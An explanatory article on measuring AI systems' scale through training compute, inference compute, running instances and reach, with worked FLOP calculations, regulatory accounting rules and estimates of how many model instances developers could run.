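# Compute and deployment breadth as measures of AI scale, and whether they track risk

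## What scale and risk mean for an AI system

People measure the scale, or size, of an artificial intelligence (AI) system mainly by how much computation goes into it and how widely it runs once its developers have finished it. Engineers need these figures for planning and budgeting. Regulators and safety researchers use them as a proxy for how dangerous a system is, because danger is harder to measure. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, singles out some models by the amount of computation that went into training them.

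Researchers disagree about how good a proxy scale is for risk, partly because they use the terms differently. "Scale" can refer to at least four quantities, which don't necessarily rise and fall together. The claim that scale "tracks" risk can also mean several things, some much easier to establish than others.

### A model trained once and run many times

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them. The weights start out more or less random. During training, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, cut into tokens (units of about three quarters of an English word), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*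 (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, separates pre-training from post-training. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers.

Training produces a file of weights. Developers may revise the weights later, but they can use them without repeating the training. Running the finished model is called inference, and each running session, with its own task and its own text so far, is an instance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from a law and technology journal, describes each text generation as using its own copy of the model. That is a fair description of separate sessions but an imprecise one of the hardware, since a server usually holds one set of weights in memory and runs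 many sessions through it at once, so a model can have many more instances than stored copies.

The public normally uses a system built around a model. In the Safety Report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components.

A model does not necessarily use all of its parameters on every token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an openly documented model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them "active", and a training set of 18 trillion tokens, or roughly 13.5 trillion words. In this "mixture of experts" design, the weights are divided into groups, and a small routing component switches on only a few groups for each token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires, while the total number determines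 how much memory the model occupies.

### Amounts of arithmetic and speeds of arithmetic

Nearly all of this arithmetic is multiplication and addition of numbers in "floating-point" form, the computer's version of scientific notation. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The research group Epoch AI counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP in its database, which Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces.

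"Compute" is the usual word for computing resources. It can mean the chips themselves, their speed, or the total number of operations they have performed. People most often confuse the last two, because their abbreviations are nearly identical. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed, while FLOP measures the total, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens to the distance a car has travelled. In an example from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion FLOP/s performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week (10^20 is a one followed by twenty zeros). A chip half as fast would take two weeks to reach the same total.

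Headlines about supercomputers report speeds. China's LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list of November 2026, ran at 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). At that rate it would perform 10^23 FLOP in half a day and 10^25 in 53 days, but 10^27 would take more than 14 years. The comparison with AI training is rough because the TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, while AI developers use shorter, less precise ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that halving the precision about doubles a chip's speed, and specialised circuits can widen the gap further. NVIDIA (2024) lists its H100 chip at up to 60 trillion operations a second at 64 bits and about 1,000 trillion at 16 bits, not counting a shortcut called sparsity that doubles the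 listed 16-bit figure.

The table below divides three totals by that 16-bit figure, 10^15 FLOP/s, and lists real models beside them. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, comes from Our World in Data and is the highest for any model in the database. The other model figures come from Epoch AI.

| Total | One H100 at full speed | 100,000 H100s at full speed | Models near this total |
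|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 3.2 years | 17 minutes | Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator (somewhat below) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 317 years | 28 hours | Inflection-2 (1.0×10^25), GPT-4 (2.1×10^25) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 32,000 years | 116 days | GPT-6 Astra (about 9.4×10^26) |

Real chips run well below full speed, so training takes longer in practice. The exponents make the differences between rows look smaller than they are. Each row is a hundred times the row above, so the bottom row is ten thousand times the top one. According to Epoch AI, 10^23 FLOP is well below the frontier, the level of the most capable models of the day.

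Chips differ in speed, so adding up a company's or a country's stock requires a common unit. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and reports the result in H100-equivalents. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures how fast the chips can run, so idle chips count as much as busy ones.

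### Four quantities that go by the name of scale

*Training compute* is the total FLOP used to produce a model's weights. Training happens before the public uses the model, and Heim and Koessler point out that developers can estimate the compute before training begins. This makes it attractive to regulators, who prefer to act early.

*Inference compute* is the FLOP used to run the finished model, and it can be measured per task or in total. Compute per task affects the quality of the answer. Developers get better answers by letting a model write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before it replies, a practice known as inference scaling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from inference scaling and post-training, and less from larger models alone. Total inference compute measures how much work the model does across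 all tasks. A single request uses a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the running total for a popular system can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

The *number of instances* is how many sessions of a model run at the same time. Companies seldom publish this figure, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Reach* is the number of people, organisations and software systems that use the model. These are separate forms of deployment breadth, because one programmer can start a thousand instances and a million subscribers run none when they aren't using the model.

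Two hypothetical systems, with invented but plausible figures, show how compute and deployment breadth can diverge. A laboratory has trained a very large model and lets forty of its own researchers use it, mostly for long automated experiments. A phone company has trained a small model and put it in a free app that answers everyday questions for fifty million people.

| | Large model in a laboratory | Small model in a phone app |
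|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^27 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Inference compute in a year | 5×10^23 FLOP | 3×10^23 FLOP |
| Instances at a typical moment | 300 | 20,000 |
| Reach | 40 people | 50 million people |

Which system is bigger depends on the measure. The laboratory's model used ten thousand times as much training compute as the app, but the app has more than a million times the reach. The two use similar amounts of inference compute, because the laboratory's model does far more arithmetic for each token and the app produces far more tokens.

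### Risk as likelihood and severity

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity, the definition that international standards bodies use. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, a convenient single number that hides the separate likelihood and severity. A one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills a million people has the same expected toll as one certain death a year. Most people do not regard these as equivalent, and regulators apparently do not either. Koessler and colleagues found that official limits on fatalities more often consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity than of a single value.

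A likelihood also needs a unit. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable. Under a limit per flight-hour, the number of crashes in a year still depends on how many hours airlines fly. Similarly, the number of AI conversations that end badly depends on how many conversations take place as well as the chance that any one of them ends badly. A model's exposure is the number of occasions on which it could cause a given harm. A system can become safer per occasion and still do more harm in total because people use it more.

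Much of what determines risk lies outside the model. Heim and Koessler list how many malicious people want to use AI, their capacity to do so, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well a society's institutions can absorb attacks and failures. The same model could therefore pose a modest risk behind a company's filters and a larger one when someone runs it on their own computer with the filters removed.

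Suppose the harm is a novel cyberattack on a power grid, and only the laboratory's model in the imagined pair has the skill for it. That model is then probably the greater worry, even though only forty people have access to it. If the harm is bad medical advice, the app is the greater worry. There is no fact about which system is riskier overall until someone specifies which harms count and how to weigh them against each other.

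### Three things "tracking risk" could mean

Heim and Koessler name "risk-tracking" as the most important of training compute's useful features, and perhaps the most controversial. They mean that compute is "indicative of a model's loss, capabilities, and risks", where loss is the size of a model's prediction errors. They reason that more compute is associated with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Since none of these links is perfect, they conclude that compute is only "a very crude proxy" for risk.

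Such a chain weakens quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each link had a correlation of 0.8, which is high by the standards of social science, and that each quantity depended linearly on the one before it and otherwise only on chance. The correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute would account for roughly a quarter of the variation in risk.

Is a quarter enough? That depends on the job, and there are at least three jobs.

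**Ranking** means ordering systems by danger, so that in any pair the system with the higher count is more dangerous. This standard is demanding because a single small model that is more dangerous than a large one violates it.

**Sorting** means separating the systems that need scrutiny from those that do not. The order within each group does not matter. Suppose six models, A to F, are listed in descending order of compute, and their true order of danger is B, C, A, E, F, D. Compute puts every model in the wrong place, but if the three most dangerous are the ones that need examining, a line between C and D still sorts all six correctly. Sorting can fail by catching harmless models or by missing dangerous ones, and the two mistakes are seldom equally serious. The first wastes an evaluator's time, while the second lets a dangerous model through unexamined.

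**Forecasting** means predicting how much risk grows as scale grows. According to Our World in Data, the computation behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or 18-fold over two years. If risk rose with the square root of compute, it would be 4.3 times as high after those two years; if it rose in proportion, 18 times; if it rose with the square, about 340 times. All three curves put every model in the same order, so even a perfect ranking can't help a forecaster choose between them. A forecaster needs to know which curve is correct and whether it will change, since improved methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year.

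Reach might also help forecast the total harm from AI systems without showing which systems are riskier. Similarly, the number of cars on the road is a decent guide to how many accidents a country will have next year, but no guide to which drivers will have them.

The distinction matters because the two sides often argue about different claims. Heim and Koessler defend compute as an "initial filter", to be followed by direct tests of what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues agree, and add that compute should not settle whether a risky activity may go ahead. Both positions are about using compute to sort models. A small model that outdoes a larger one refutes ranking by compute, but it counts against the filter only if it was dangerous enough to need scrutiny and fell below the compute threshold. Defenders, in turn, cannot predict how dangerous next year's models will be from evidence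 that a filter caught the right ones last year. Heim and Koessler suggest using the number of users alongside compute to catch the most widely used models, though nobody has that number before a model is deployed.

### An example model

The example model used to illustrate these counts is a hypothetical language model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. These figures are plausible. The Marin model was trained on about as many tokens, and the example model has several times as many active parameters. Its total parameter count can be left unspecified, because estimating its training compute requires only the number of active parameters and training tokens.

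## Counting the compute used to train a model

Developers and outside researchers count training compute either from the model's design and the amount of text it learned from, or from the chips used and how long they ran. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, and accepts either. The two methods give nearly the same answer when the information is good. Large disagreements come from missing information or from different decisions about which arithmetic to include in the total.

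### Counting from the architecture

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations each active weight requires per token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the weight multiplies an incoming number and the product goes into a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which traces the prediction error back through the network with two calculations per weight. One multiplies the error signal by the weight to find how much the incoming number contributed to the error. The other multiplies the error signal by the incoming number to find how the weight should change. Each takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass requires 4 FLOP and the full cycle requires 6. Training adjusts the weights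 only once per batch, often after millions of tokens, so this step adds almost no compute.

For the example model, this gives 6 × 10^11 parameters × 2×10^13 tokens = 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

The Commission's version of the formula uses the total number of parameters because it applies to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a minority of its parameters for each token, so the total badly overstates the compute. The Marin model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and 18 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, but using all its parameters in the formula would give 5.8×10^25, which is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act.

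Training compute depends as much on the number of tokens as on the number of parameters. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which used 7.5×10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but used more compute, 1.3×10^23 FLOP, because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Repeated text counts each time the model is trained on it. A third model was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

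The formula leaves out the arithmetic that relates each token to earlier tokens in the same passage, which grows with the passage's length. For a standard dense model with 100 billion parameters, this arithmetic adds roughly 6% to the formula's total when the training passages are 8,000 tokens long, and roughly doubles the total when they are 130,000 tokens long.

### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

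training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the chips' average speed as a fraction of their peak speed. It stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Suppose the example model's developers used 10,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation. Together the chips would perform 4×10^18 FLOP per second and reach 1.2×10^25 FLOP, the same total as before, in 35 days (about 3 million seconds). With 5,000 chips, the run would take 70 days. Either way, it would use 8.4 million chip-hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for similar chips, at which the run would cost between $13 million and $25 million.

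Utilisation is the weak point, since outsiders can rarely observe it. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for ordinary training on the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, but give different ranges in their text (5% to 20%) and appendix (1% to 10%). An observer who knew the example model's chips and dates, but had to guess utilisation from the range for ordinary training, would estimate a total between 4.5×10^24 and 1.1×10^25.

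The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* describes a cruder version that multiplies chip-days by peak speed and omits utilisation. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. For the example model, this method gives 3×10^25, which is two and a half times too high. It is somewhat useful as a first check because it overestimates compute, and the Forum suggests it mainly for deciding which models need a more careful count.

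### Which arithmetic belongs in the total

So far the example model has had one training run on a fixed body of text. Actual development is more complicated, and two companies that did identical work could report different totals depending on what they counted. The Forum and the Commission have each published rules for what to include.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
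| Low-precision arithmetic | Counts like any other | Counts like any other |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Does not count | Need not count |
| Abandoned versions and experiments | Do not count | Need not count, if only people learned from them |
| Generating synthetic training data | No rule | Counts, unless the data is public |
| Training the larger model in distillation | No rule | Need not count |
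| Acceptable error | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | 30% of the reported estimate |

The Forum and the Commission both ignore number precision when counting operations. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can finish training in about half the time, but the number of operations doesn't change, so the example model's total stays at 1.2×10^25. The Forum ignores precision because it considers the number of operations the main driver of capability. According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision in its database either. Precision still matters when compute is estimated from the hardware used, because a wrong guess about it can double or halve the estimate.

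**Reinforcement learning** is harder to account for. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating an attempt requires only forward passes, which take 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, while training on it takes 6. Suppose the example model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on a tenth of them. Generation takes 2×10^24 FLOP and training takes 6×10^23. Counting only the training adds 5% to the model's total, while counting both adds 22%.

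The Forum has no rule for reinforcement learning, and the Commission's annex does not mention it. But the annex contains two definitions of training compute that would treat it differently. To decide whether a model poses "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models, providers add up all the compute that contributed to its capabilities, which presumably includes generating text during reinforcement learning. For other models, they count only compute that contributes directly to changes in the weights. Under either definition, they may leave out the compute used to train a separate model that scores the text.

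**Synthetic data** is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. It doesn't count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public data.

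In **distillation**, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the example model is the teacher and generates a trillion tokens, which takes 2×10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 3 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 1.8×10^22. Under the Commission's rules, the student's total is about 2.2×10^23, less than a fiftieth of the compute used to train the teacher. The rules exclude the teacher's training compute, which is practical because the student's developer may not know that figure. The teacher's owner may not even have agreed to the distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But the student has learned from a much larger training run than its own total suggests, so this exclusion probably weakens the link between compute and ability more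 than the other accounting choices do.

**Fine-tuning**, further training that adapts a finished model, raises the opposite problem, which is double counting. If a company spends 10^22 FLOP adapting the example model, the new model's total is 1.201×10^25, because the Commission includes the compute behind any weights the company started from. This total is reasonable for judging one model, but adding such totals together is misleading. Five such variants would seem to have taken 6×10^25 FLOP, when the original developer and the adapters together used about a fifth of that. Denain and Wu avoid this double counting when they add up a company's runs. The Forum also wants to reduce developers' paperwork, so it recommends that they report only the best variant of each base model in a given period, such as six months.

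Both bodies leave out failed experiments, even when researchers learned from them how to make the final run succeed. The Commission counts compute only if it improved the model itself, not just its developers' understanding.

The Forum permits a 5% error from simplifications in the arithmetic, such as ignoring minor components of the network. The Commission permits a 30% error in the whole estimate, including uncertainty about a run that has not finished. For the example model, a 30% margin gives a range of 8.4×10^24 to 1.56×10^25, which includes the EU threshold.

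### Estimating what developers don't publish

A 30% error is small for an outside estimate. Epoch AI has no training-compute figure for about half of the 1,102 models it classes as notable, and Our World in Data notes that many of the missing figures are for the newest leading models.

When a developer has published a model's architecture and the amount of training data, Epoch AI prefers to count operations. Otherwise, it estimates compute from the hardware or the cost of training. Its estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, relied on indirect evidence. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and a third party's estimate to put the number of H100s between 40,000 and 100,000. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the two ranges gives 3.6 million to 16.5 million chip-days. At 40% utilisation, a figure assumed here for illustration,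 that is about 1.2×10^26 to 5.7×10^26 FLOP.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI infers compute from performance. To find Chinese models that might exceed 10^25 FLOP, it looked for ones that scored higher on public leaderboards than models known to fall just short of that total. It then estimated their compute from benchmark scores. Image and video models had few standard benchmarks, so it used measures such as people's preferences between outputs. These estimates are useful for counting large models, but researchers can't use them as evidence that compute predicts capability, because the method assumes it does.

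Epoch AI grades each entry by confidence, and each grade stands for a 90% interval:

| Grade | Typical evidence | Margin | A central estimate of 1.2×10^25 would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Technical details from the developer | 3 times either way | 4×10^24 to 3.6×10^25 |
| Likely | A detailed leak, or the size of a data centre | 10 times either way | 1.2×10^24 to 1.2×10^26 |
| Speculative | Models with similar capabilities | 31 times either way | 3.9×10^23 to 3.7×10^26 |

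The grade reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter and data figures, so the compute figure may be more certain than the grade suggests. Even so, the margins of error are wide enough to make some comparisons between models wrong. If two models are graded "likely" and one's estimate is ten times the other's, there is about a one in eight chance that the model with the lower estimate used more compute, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed around each estimate on a logarithmic scale.

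### The largest known runs

The largest known training run is GPT-6 Astra's, at about 9.4×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI had previously listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, with an estimate of about 5×10^26 FLOP. A larger run may well exist, because the newest leading models often lack compute estimates.

*Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article, lists the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-1 took 1.8×10^19 FLOP in 2018, and GPT-2 took about 300 times as much a year later. GPT-3.5 took 2.6×10^24 FLOP, and GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 in 2023. GPT-6 Astra took more than fifty million times as much as GPT-1.

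The compute used to train GPT models grew more than fifteenfold a year from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Growth then slowed to roughly threefold a year, for a total of about 45-fold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra's in September 2026.

Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The 4.3-fold figure from Our World in Data covers notable models of every kind since 2010, so the two do not conflict. The compute used in the largest known training run has recently grown more slowly than either rate. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and at fivefold growth a year, the largest run fourteen months later would have used about 6.5 times as much compute. GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used 1.9 times as much. This may indicate a slowdown, but both models' compute figures are uncertain estimates,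 and one undisclosed run could change the result.

A new model does not always use more training compute than the last. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, and probably did not take the time to scale post-training further because of market pressure. Epoch AI also predicted that "GPT-6" would use more compute than GPT-4.5, which is very likely correct based on its current estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

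Under the hardware formula, developers can increase training compute with more chips, faster chips, better utilisation or longer runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, but runs will not keep getting longer indefinitely. Chips and methods keep improving, so at some point a developer does better to start a shorter run later than a very long one now. If run times stop increasing, Epoch AI expects that compute may grow more slowly after 2027, unless developers compensate by adding chips faster.

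### How much of a developer's compute goes into one run

These totals cover only the final run, which produces the released model. Before that run, researchers test ideas at small scale, generate data and train models that they never release. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a long and costly run.

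Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went into the final training runs of released models. The $5 billion figure is based on press reports of investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year, and on Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years.

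The first analysis covered only one company in one year, which might have been unusual. Denain and Wu repeated it for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Developer | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
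| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final runs account for less than a quarter of spending at all three companies, although OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times the others'. The exact percentages are less certain. For example, one video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

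The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments involve failed jobs and idle time between runs, so a dollar of research usually buys fewer FLOP than a dollar of final training. If final runs got twice as many FLOP per dollar as experiments did, they would account for about 18% of FLOP at OpenAI, 22% at Z.ai and 37% at MiniMax, still a minority at all three. The shares also depend on the accounting rules. Denain and Wu count generating synthetic data as research, while the Commission would add much of it to the model's own total.

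This gap may help competitors, because a company that learns from the leaders which methods work could skip many of the experiments and reach a similar result for a fraction of the cost. Such a company would probably spend a larger share of its research budget on final runs. MiniMax spends a larger share than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

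Developers use only part of their chips for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million), about 17 times its capacity two years earlier. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and development, including training, and the other half to serve users. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the whole fleet could have trained the example model in about five hours and GPT-6 Astra in 16 days.

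Anthropic's spending is similarly out of proportion to the compute used to train most of its models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the models it released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP each, according to an Anthropic disclosure reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). At the H100 prices and utilisation used for the example model, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost between $100 million and $210 million, or about 1% to 2% of that quarter's spending.

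## Counting running instances

A training run's compute is fixed once the run ends, but the number of running instances changes constantly. Outsiders estimate it from the number of chips or from the amount of text that models generate. The number of instances per chip varies, which complicates both estimates.

To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore batch sessions, fetching the weights once to generate the next token for many of them. High total output depends on serving many clients at once, according to Tom's Hardware. Each session runs more slowly as a result.

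MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, measured this trade-off on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system in November 2026, and Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives the results. The system wrote 161 tokens a second for each user with five requests in progress, and 32 a second for each with 1,536 in progress. The busier setting therefore ran 307 times as many instances at a fifth of the speed, and produced 61 times as much text in total. How many instances the system can run depends on the minimum speed chosen for each.

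Sessions also spend much of their time idle. A chatbot waits for its user to type, and an agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using other software) waits for programs to finish. If someone leaves a chat window open all day, the model may write for only two minutes of that time. A count of open sessions can therefore be many times higher than a count of sessions in which the model is currently writing.

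Demand determines how many instances are running. This number is also different from the number the hardware could run, which depends on the chips and the model. The gap may be large for frontier models, since Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Most published estimates are of hardware capacity, which researchers have calculated from training compute, the amount of text that models produce, or the memory on the chips.

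### Reusing the training budget

The simplest estimate asks how many instances a developer could run with the compute it spent on training. Each token takes 6 FLOP per active parameter in training but only 2 when the model runs. For a model with N active parameters and D training tokens:

tokens the budget pays for = 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The example model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, so the same amount of compute could generate 60 trillion tokens. An instance that generates 50 tokens a second without a break produces about 1.58 billion in a year. The training compute could therefore keep about 38,000 instances running for a year.

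The number of parameters cancels out, so under this method a developer who uses more compute to train a bigger model on the same number of tokens gets bigger instances but, somewhat oddly, no more of them. The Marin model took about a fifth as much compute to train as the example model, but it was trained on nearly as many tokens (18 trillion). That compute would run 34,000 instances of it for a year, almost as many as for the example model.

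The 38,000 figure also holds only if the developer stops when the budget runs out, but the chips are still there after training. The example model's 10,000 H100s performed 4×10^18 FLOP per second during training. If they did useful arithmetic at the same rate afterwards, they could write 20 million tokens a second, enough for 400,000 instances at once. This is about ten times the first estimate because the training run lasted 35 days and a year is about ten times as long. If the developer had trained the model on 5,000 chips over 70 days, the training compute would be the same, but the chips could run only 200,000 instances.

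Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the chips used to train it. Davidson assumed that training took 3×10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which implies about 3×10^18 FLOP per second, and that generating each token took 10^12 FLOP. The chips could therefore generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies writing ten tokens a second each. Davidson then assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training compute would rise a hundredfold per generation, but the number of copies would rise only tenfold, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. In 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly forecast that the hardware used to train a model could run millions of instances of it. Holden Karnofsky used the same idea in 2022 to estimate that several hundred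 million copies of a human-level system could run.

These results depend heavily on the speed chosen. At ten tokens a second instead of 50, the example model's budget would be enough to run 190,000 instances for a year. Uncertainty about the model also matters. Unconfirmed reports put GPT-4 at 1.76 trillion parameters. Assuming its training run lasted 100 days, the chips used for it could run about 52,000 instances if every parameter was active and each instance had to write about 13 tokens a second. They could run 5.9 million if only a tenth of the parameters were active and each instance only had to match a human typist, at a little over one token a second.

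Two further assumptions make the count too high. The method assumes that chips do as much useful arithmetic when writing text as they do in training, which is rarely true. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% utilisation for inference, which would cut the example model's 400,000 instances to between 50,000 and 300,000. The method also assumes that the model only writes tokens, although reading a new token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. If the example model read one new token for every token it wrote, the count would halve.

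The opposite error, an undercount, is probably larger for a big company, because the chips used for one training run are only some of its chips. Epoch AI attributes roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents to OpenAI, which is 170 times the example model's cluster. At 5% to 30% utilisation, those chips would have enough arithmetic capacity to run between 8.5 million and 51 million instances of the example model, if OpenAI used them for nothing else.

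### Dividing output by a worker's day

A count of instances is a poor measure of how much work they do. In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to measure the work directly by dividing the tokens that OpenAI's models produced in a day by the tokens a person processes in a working day. It estimated about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI estimated the output in two ways. In one, it inferred from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. At the low utilisation typical of inference, those chips would perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably had between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters, so each token took 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP. This gave an estimate of between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

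The other estimate started from ChatGPT's traffic, which was 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025 and would have reached about 4 billion by September at its recent growth rate. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Other companies' software that uses the model through OpenAI's API would add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined both approaches to get a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

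It compared the OpenAI figure with one for Google, whose models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day. The similarity is reassuring, but this is only a rough check because Google's figure may include text that users submitted, while OpenAI's covers only text that the model wrote.

The estimate for humans is much less certain. Epoch AI adopted a figure of around 380 words a minute for human thought, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But this treats a token from GPT-5 as equal in value to a token of human thought, and models often use many tokens on simple tasks.

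Epoch AI also made an estimate from finished tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had timed people on software tasks and run models on the same ones. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output would equal that of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The published median of 7 million combines the two approaches.

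The task-based figure is the better guide to software work because it measures what the model accomplishes, but it may not apply to other work. In translation, for instance, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than the thinking-speed measure assigns to a person. However many workers the calculation gives, they can only do tasks that the model can do, and Epoch AI says explicitly that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

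A digital worker is also a different unit from an instance. Producing 19 trillion tokens a day would take about 4.4 million instances, each writing 50 tokens a second around the clock. Each instance would write 4.3 million tokens a day, which equals 18 working days of human thought but only half a day to five and a half days of work on METR's tasks. The 4.4 million figure is a rough average for OpenAI in autumn 2025. It is closer to a count of running instances than the other figures here because it is based partly on actual traffic.

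The traffic method has probably become less reliable since then. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running models, cites an OpenAI figure showing that by June 2026 the coding agent Codex produced 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT among enterprise customers. A person can give an agent one instruction and receive hours of work, so the number of messages is no longer a good guide to the number of tokens.

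### Why comparing with the brain gives a smaller number

Some researchers divide a company's compute by the computing power of a human brain instead of counting tokens. A common estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, or 8.6×10^19 FLOP a day. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would then support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the published figures imply that it is about 60 to 70 times smaller.

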